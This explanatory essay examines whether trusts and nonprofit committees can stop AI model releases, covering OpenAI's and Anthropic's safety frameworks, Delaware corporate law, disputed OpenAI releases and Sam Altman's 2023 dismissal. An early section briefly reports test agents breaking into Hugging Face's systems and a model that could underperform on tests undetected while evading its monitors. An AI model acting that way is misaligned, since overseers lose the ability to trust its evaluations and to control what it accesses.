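# Can trusts and nonprofit committees insulated from shareholders stop the release of an AI model?

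## What release authority is, and how a body can be insulated from shareholders

Release authority is the power to decide on or prevent the release of a particular AI model. In most companies, the chief executive holds it and answers to a board of directors that the shareholders elect. Two of the largest AI developers are structured differently. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects a majority of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and a committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. These bodies are insulated, meaning that their members do not answer to shareholders and should have no financial stake in the outcome.

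In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced a decision of the kind these bodies exist for. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Further tests confirmed that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes how the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser, chained them together and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it built stronger safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks, after agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after judging the safeguards sufficient. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published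 the same day, lists a remaining concern that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when researchers told it to evade its monitors.

A delay like this costs money because an unreleased model earns nothing while rivals keep selling theirs. The new monitoring also adds overhead, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts at about 20% of compute. Neither of OpenAI's September posts names the person or committee that decided when to stop and when to go ahead. Astra is evidence that a company can slow itself down. The harder case is when management wants to release a model and someone who has read the same test results disagrees. That person needs a veto that management cannot override.

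### From test results to a release

Developers publish their release procedures in safety frameworks, which state what risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. If the panel is unsure, it can ask for deeper research.

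For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or find them insufficient and propose others. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

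The recommendation goes to the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the panel's members and chair for one-year terms. It can also decide without the panel, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision, but the chief executive does not have to wait for the board before making one.

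Anthropic's procedure is similar, and its executives also decide by default. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about development and deployment. The board and the trust receive the report after that, with one exception described below.

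OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026. That month, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, refers readers to the older framework for the rules on who decides.

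### Advice, veto, approval and appointment

A body can hold four quite different powers over a decision like this, and public statements about "oversight" often blur them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a release but cannot stop it. Its objection can embarrass an executive who ignores it, especially since employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation.

A body can stop the release of an AI model if it holds a veto, which is the power to block a decision that someone else makes by default. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds one. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would permit the release. But the model ships unless the committee objects, so the committee is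 responsible for finding out about any problem and acting in time.

If a decision requires a body's approval, the company cannot act until the body agrees, so executives have to bring it the evidence. Anthropic's board and trust have a narrow power of this kind. Both must approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the argument for going ahead, that is, when the company argues that its model adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. This is approval of a report rather than of a release, and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months without tying them to each new model.

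Appointment power is the power to choose and remove a company's directors, but not to make decisions for them. Over several years it may matter more than a veto, because it shapes who runs the company and what they expect to be able to do without consequences. It is poorly suited to stopping a release that is three weeks away, because trustees who object would have to persuade the sitting directors, or else replace some with people who share their objection and have the new board act before the launch. The threat of removal might work faster, if the directors believed it.

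### Why keep shareholders out of it

The basic argument for insulating release decisions from shareholders is that a company collects the revenue from a release, while part of any harm falls on people who never dealt with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's delay would cost a company $200 million and remove a one-in-fifty chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The company would bear $5 billion of that damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. Shareholders' expected loss from releasing now is therefore $100 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so they do better if the company goes ahead. The expected loss to everyone, including shareholders, is $1 billion, so waiting is clearly right.

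The benefits of a release can also outweigh its harms, and outsiders share in those benefits. In Astra's case, they included security teams who wanted to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers did. The case for insulation is that people whose wealth or jobs depend on the share price are badly placed to weigh the benefits against the harms.

According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's founders also wanted the trust because the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies from outside do not yet restrain AI companies. The three lawyers helped design the trust for Anthropic, so they are describing their own client's motive. They add that the founders thought commercial success was necessary for leadership on safety, which is why the trust's purpose includes profit alongside the mission.

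A company cannot easily replace such a body with a fixed rule against releasing any model above a certain score, because nobody knows which score to set. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. OpenAI likewise bases its threshold findings on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. When a release depends on judgment, it matters a good deal who does the judging. A fixed rule may also miss a new danger that no existing threshold covers.

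Insulation removes pressure from shareholders but not from rivals, so a trustee with no shares could still find arguments based on competition convincing. Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without those safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival.

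### The legal tools

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in someone else's interest. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, they ordinarily owe it to the shareholders. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider other people "only instrumentally to advance that end", in the words of a court quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). An ordinary board may still delay a model to avoid a disaster, because a disaster would hurt the shareholders too, but it may not sacrifice their long-term returns purely for the sake of other people.

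A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

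Only shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. At a company worth $100 billion, 2% would be $2 billion. The statute gives outsiders no claim on the directors, so someone harmed by a release cannot sue them for balancing those interests badly. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

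Shareholders who do sue will find it hard to win. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the first written Delaware ruling on what PBC directors owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash and accepted a rescue that let two of its lenders raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. They paid $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. An ordinary board would have had to show that it made a reasonable effort to get the best price. In July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule does not apply to a PBC and dismissed the case under a safe harbour in the statute. The safe harbour protects directors who had no personal stake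 in a decision and informed themselves before making it, unless the decision was so bad that no sensible person could have agreed to it. The shareholders had challenged only the search for better terms, and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected.

That dispute was about a loan, but the safe harbour covers any decision that involves the three-way balance. It should therefore protect a PBC board that holds back a profitable model, as well as one that reads alarming test results, discusses them properly and releases the model anyway. PBC status allows directors to refuse a release but would require them to do so only in extreme cases.

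A clause that limits what directors may consider goes further. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required, as a condition, that the for-profit company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Directors therefore can't use expected revenue to answer a safety objection, but the clause doesn't specify how much risk the mission allows.

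The remaining tools determine who picks the directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and it can control a for-profit company through the right to appoint and remove the company's board, as the OpenAI Foundation does. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". This gives the public an enforcer that the PBC statute does not provide.

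A company can also create a special class of shares with its own voting rights. Anthropic's Class T stock elects directors and carries almost no claim on profits. An ordinary trust would hold such shares for beneficiaries, who would have their own interests and could go to court over them. Delaware also permits a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries, so the trust agreement must specify who may enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's agreement gives this power to the company itself and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

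### Five questions about any such body

Whether a particular trust or committee could stop a particular model's release depends on how the body's designers combined these tools, and on some factors outside the law.

1. Does the body have a legal power over this release? A right to choose directors, or to read a report once the executives have approved it, is a power over something else. The source of the power matters too. A company can rewrite its own safety policy far more easily than its charter or a bargain with an attorney general, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. One of them, in April, gave the trust more say over outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

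2. Does it learn of the danger in time? Astra went from OpenAI's first public warning to release in 27 days. A body that meets quarterly, or hears only what executives choose to pass on, could miss the whole episode.

3. Are its members independent? Shares and salaries bear on this, and so do overlapping seats. Delaware required OpenAI to have at least two foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, which leaves the others free to sit on both. The legal test of a conflict is also looser than the everyday one: under the PBC statute, owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in the balancing.

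4. Can it make a refusal stick? Executives can threaten to resign, staff to follow them and investors to withhold money. A body may be entirely within its rights and still have to back down.

5. Who checks the body itself? Trustees can be wrong, or asleep, and unelected people who answer to no one are an odd remedy for unaccountable power. But anyone able to overrule a foolish refusal can probably overrule a wise one as well. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, an arrangement that Morley and colleagues call "a kind of failsafe".

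## OpenAI's releases of 2022 and 2023: a board that was not told

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more legal power than a veto over releases would have given it. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that built and sold the models, as it still does today. The directors had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to a New Yorker article quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. They could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nothing in the structure prevented them from ordering him to hold back a model.

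Altman sat on the board, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. So when former directors say the board did not know about a release, they presumably mean the members who did not work at the company.

OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor that built its own products on OpenAI's models, created the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to examine potentially risky models before users got access to them, according to Local News Matters (2026). The DSB was an internal review group separate from the nonprofit's board, whose directors did not review models themselves. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who became a director in late 2021, testified that the DSB's procedures grew "less slapdash" during her tenure but that she still worried about its "fragility".

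The board therefore needed someone to tell it what the DSB had reviewed and decided. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the directors informed, as Piedmont Exedra reports.

Much of the evidence on whether they did comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and on 18 May the judge accepted that verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the witnesses' accounts of the releases were accurate.

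### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner first gave the board's side publicly in a May 2024 interview, saying "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (reported in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played to the jury two years later (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*).

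Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, supported her account. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But she said she considered Altman a friend, and as a director she had voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal that Musk was attacking in court. This episode is the best supported of the four because two directors with quite different loyalties agree on it.

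The complaint is that the directors were not told, rather than that a safety review was missing. Boards do not usually approve individual products. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who run the organisation but does not manage it. Altman may well have thought that launching a chatbot was a management decision.

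Late notice is a serious problem, though, for a board that is supposed to be able to stop a release. Directors who read about a launch on Twitter can still order the company to withdraw the product, but the public is already using it, and a withdrawal is harder to justify than another month of tests before release.

### GPT-4 before its public release

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the extract.

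If the account is right, the directors were worse off than they had been with ChatGPT, because a director who has been told that the reviewers approved everything has less reason to ask questions than one who has heard nothing about a launch. It is harder to judge Altman from the episode, because an honest mistake about the status of two features would have looked the same to the board as a deliberate falsehood.

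In the other episode, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, according to Windows Central, which was retelling a Wall Street Journal report. Hagey's account adds that Altman did not tell the board about the test. Toner testified in a deposition that she had learned that Microsoft had released a version without the DSB's approval, which partly supports this account.

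Microsoft, the company that bypassed the DSB, had set it up jointly with OpenAI. OpenAI's directors could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive but no one at Microsoft, which they could constrain only through the contracts between the two companies. In 2023 they approved a new contract, under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. A contract like that would have been the natural place to require the DSB's approval before Microsoft made any OpenAI model available to users, and to set a penalty for proceeding without it.

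### GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute that received the most attention at the trial was over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

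Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Her testimony is firsthand evidence that the accounts differed, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon or heard a more definite answer than Kwon meant to give.

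News reports of her testimony often mention only "a new AI model", but Sutskever's evidence connects it to GPT-4 Turbo. In 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer called the episode "the Turbo matter" when she questioned him about that section in October 2025. McCauley also described Altman's claim about the legal department in her deposition, according to a Business Insider report that SarkariForms reposted, although the report seems to conflate the episode with Microsoft's test in India.

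Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a DSB review, and that Altman had told the board the model did not need one. Murati says she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway, according to AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools. Both could be right if the review came after the launch. If the accounts conflict, Murati was better placed to know, because she says she arranged the review herself.

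Murati's version makes OpenAI's safety record look better, but it doesn't do much to show what the board knew. If it is right, the DSB examined the model, but a director responsible for overseeing the company still believed when she testified that it had not.

There was a reasonable case for exempting GPT-4 Turbo. It was a revision of a model that OpenAI had already released, and fully reviewing every revision would slow a company's releases. But it matters who grants the exemption. If an executive can announce that the lawyers have cleared a model, and nobody checks, the DSB reviews only the models that executives choose to send it.

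Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. On those assumptions, Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to, since his subject was the responsibilities of a nonprofit board.

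That seems a fair answer, and his point about safe models is good. Nobody can be sure a model is harmless before examining it, and a company used to skipping the review for small upgrades may find it hard to insist on one when a model is dangerous. However, Molo's assumptions do not match Murati's testimony, which supports the claim that Altman said something false but not the claim that the model was released unreviewed. Schizer's opinion covered both together, so it does not apply directly to a case in which a colleague caught the false statement and the review went ahead.

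### Altman's and OpenAI's answers

Altman took the stand on 12 May and rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). His lawyers later called Molo's cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reports, and OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor.

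Musk's commercial interest in damaging OpenAI has no bearing on what Kwon said about GPT-4 Turbo or on how many GPT-4 features the DSB had approved. Altman's general denials do not address either point.

OpenAI's lawyers made a more specific challenge when they questioned Sutskever. He conceded that he had never spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and that Murati was his source for what he wrote about the episode. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but later realised he had been relying on secondhand information. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

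The case against Altman is weaker than it might appear because much of it depends on Murati's reliability. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all describe a false claim about the legal department, but Sutskever was repeating Murati, and McCauley was one of the directors who received his memo, so her account may also come from Murati. Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and she testified that Altman had undermined her. But she also said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, and her evidence that the DSB reviewed the model helps OpenAI. A witness who only wanted to hurt Altman would probably have left that out.

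### Control without information

Even if OpenAI is right on every disputed point, and Altman misremembered the DSB's decisions on GPT-4, misunderstood Kwon, and never meant to mislead anyone, the outside directors would still have learned about ChatGPT after the public did and had a wrong idea of what the DSB had approved. They had full legal control of the company, but this did not get them timely information about its releases.

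The directors bear some of the responsibility. A board that can dismiss a chief executive can also demand notice before every launch and have the reviewers send it their decisions directly. With notice, the board would have known about ChatGPT before its launch. With the DSB's decisions, it would have seen immediately that the DSB had approved one GPT-4 feature, not three. Almost a year passed between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo, long enough to set up both arrangements. Toner said that as a director she was "used to the board not being informed about things".

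Better information might not have changed any of these releases, since directors who heard about ChatGPT in advance could easily have approved it, but it would have given them the chance to decide. If Murati's account is right, the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo because one executive doubted what another had told her and asked a lawyer. She could do that because she worked at OpenAI and knew whom to ask. The outside directors had greater powers but less access, and they heard about the episode from Sutskever, who kept his memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

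McCauley testified that by then the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They had no independent source of information about releases, and in November 2023 they used their strongest power and dismissed him.

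## The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

By November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board was down to six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board. The three outside directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Removing Altman required a majority of four, so the outside directors needed an insider's vote. Brockman was Altman's closest ally, so Sutskever was the only insider likely to vote with them.

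Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he explained that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession for different reasons, and the board became able to dismiss Altman largely because of who had happened to leave.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever raised serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). After some discussion, one of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked for screenshots, and Sutskever wrote the 52-page memo. It began with the charge that Altman consistently lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a memo criticising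 Brockman. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, with whom he had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

In October, Toner, an OpenAI director, had co-published a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she says Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, while they were already talking seriously about dismissing him. In a milder Wall Street Journal account, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one of them with the misleading impression that another wanted Toner removed.

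Like Altman, Sutskever disliked the paper. He considered its publication "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing Toner from the board. But if an ally of Altman had taken her seat, there would have been only three votes to remove Altman instead of four, which may partly explain why the directors then moved so quickly.

### From the vote to the return

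On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Neither Altman nor Brockman took part. The board announced the decision on Friday 17 November and gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and three more people left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

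Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by Saturday he had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for the departing team. According to Local News Matters, McCauley testified that she and other directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

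Sutskever recalled that on Saturday or Sunday, the directors also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, a competitor, about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. Anthropic's representatives were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. Toner testified that it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026).

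Over the same weekend the board was also talking to Altman about coming back. On Sunday evening he and Murati began texting, and they exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours. When she told him that the directors were firm, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". The directors had instead chosen a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a further statement they stood by the dismissal and said that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented them from supervising the company. Murati appears to have refused to sign it.

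On Monday 20 November OpenAI had its third chief executive in four days, and Microsoft was offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, whose vote had made the dismissal possible, also signed.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023). He formally resumed his post on 29 November (Metz, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, 2023). The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind Altman's dismissal to keep a seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their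 board seats at that point.

Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. He said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Taylor pointed out that the outgoing board had technically made the appointments. Both accounts can be true, because the nonprofit kept its legal power to choose its directors but for a few days used it subject to Microsoft's approval, even though Microsoft had no formal right to approve or reject them.

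### Why the directors dismissed him

The document that the directors signed to dismiss Altman changed who ran OpenAI, but did not hold back or withdraw a model. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" about lies, the same resistance to oversight, and complaints from OpenAI's senior staff. The disputed releases of 2022 and 2023 counted as examples of the pattern. At the trial, Altman said "I was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

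The trial did not decide between them. Musk lost on timing alone and vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Sutskever's memo was weak evidence for so large a decision. He named people who could confirm its stories and suggested that the board speak to some of them, but he had not spoken to them and did not know whether anyone had. Asked why he had not approached them, he said that it "didn't occur to me". He also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since denied that it fired Altman. He says that Altman gave up one of two incompatible jobs when asked to. That might effectively be a dismissal, but a phone call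 to Graham before the vote would have shown the directors that the claim was open to dispute.

However, the outside directors relied on more than the memo. They knew firsthand how they had learned of ChatGPT, and Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told them added to concerns they already had.

The fullest investigation of the dismissal began on 8 December 2023, when a special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself.

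WilmerHale found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hurriedly, without telling important outsiders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

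The review also found that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman, though people who cite the review in his favour tend to leave this out. So the directors did dismiss him because they thought he had not been candid with them, but the summary does not settle whether they were right.

*OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* points out that Toner had accused Altman of misleading the board and had not claimed that a product was dangerous. The finding on product safety therefore doesn't contradict her, though some readers have thought it does. Her distrust of Altman is still relevant to safety, because the board relied on him to learn which reviews had taken place.

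The review is limited as evidence because the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and outsiders have only their summary. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed to assess the investigation. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

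After the review, the new board declared its full confidence in Altman, returned him to the board and elected three more directors. It also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The previous board had no such hotline and had relied on one executive's screenshots.

### Why a lawful decision did not hold

The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they reversed the decision within five days, most immediately because the employees could leave. California law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so OpenAI's researchers could have started elsewhere the following week. Much of the company's value lay in what those people knew. Without them, the board would have been left with the company's name, its existing models and contracts it had no staff to fulfil.

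At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her position is defensible for a nonprofit, since a charity exists for its purpose and closing a sufficiently dangerous laboratory could serve humanity. Sutskever accepted that this might be true in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but thought it was definitely not true in November 2023. Even if Toner was right in principle, it was a hard argument to make to people whose cooperation the board needed by Monday.

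Many employees also had money at stake. They held equity in the company and were waiting to sell some of it, at a valuation of about $86 billion, in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. A collapse of the company would have ended the sale. The independent directors held no equity, by design, so they did not share this financial risk when they decided to remove Altman.

It is hard to say how much the money mattered, because loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's behavior and fear for the work also gave people reasons to sign the letter. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned that weekend about losing his own equity, and his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth.

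Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. An employee who resigns alone loses a salary and changes nothing, so even a very angry workforce may stay. Nadella offered to hire everyone, so the team could move together and continue its work. At the trial, he acknowledged that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). An offer that large suggests that Microsoft was ready to compensate employees for much of what they would lose on their shares.

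Few other companies could have matched Microsoft's offer. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, built the supercomputers it used and held a licence to commercialise its technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would still have the technology and the machines, and would now have the staff too. Nadella testified, "It all just doesn't disappear," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

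Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, and said he wanted to help the directors regain control of their employees and keep the team from leaving for competitors. But Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was proposing, which suggests that Nadella played a more active role. Microsoft's job offer would have had much the same effect whatever Nadella intended. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats and "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. If the directors had held out, the same researchers would have done the same work at Microsoft, which owed its duties to shareholders and had no nonprofit above it. Even a director who cared only about the mission could therefore conclude that it was better to bring Altman back.

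The board also gave people very little reason to take its side. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from the directors about what Altman had done, and he was left to guess at "jealousies". Employees had only the announcement's single sentence about candour. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objects partly on grounds of legitimacy, because four people had put a company, and perhaps the wider public, at risk and explained themselves only in the vaguest terms. An unelected body has to rely mostly on its reasons to win support, because neither voters nor owners chose it.

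The board struggled partly because Murati, the person best placed to support its decision, would not do so publicly. Toner testified that Murati had told the directors she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. The directors thought she was the person who could do that, by telling her staff that her own complaints had contributed to it. According to Toner, Murati did not realise how much influence she had.

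Finally, the directors had prepared no measure short of dismissal. They could lawfully have ordered the company to notify them of every launch, or put Altman on leave while outside lawyers investigated. But either step would have alerted Altman, and Sutskever believed that he would then make the discussions disappear. So they went from private conversations straight to dismissal, without an investigation. WilmerHale's later inquiry took three months, and one on that scale would have been difficult to conduct in secret.

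### Powerless, or badly prepared?

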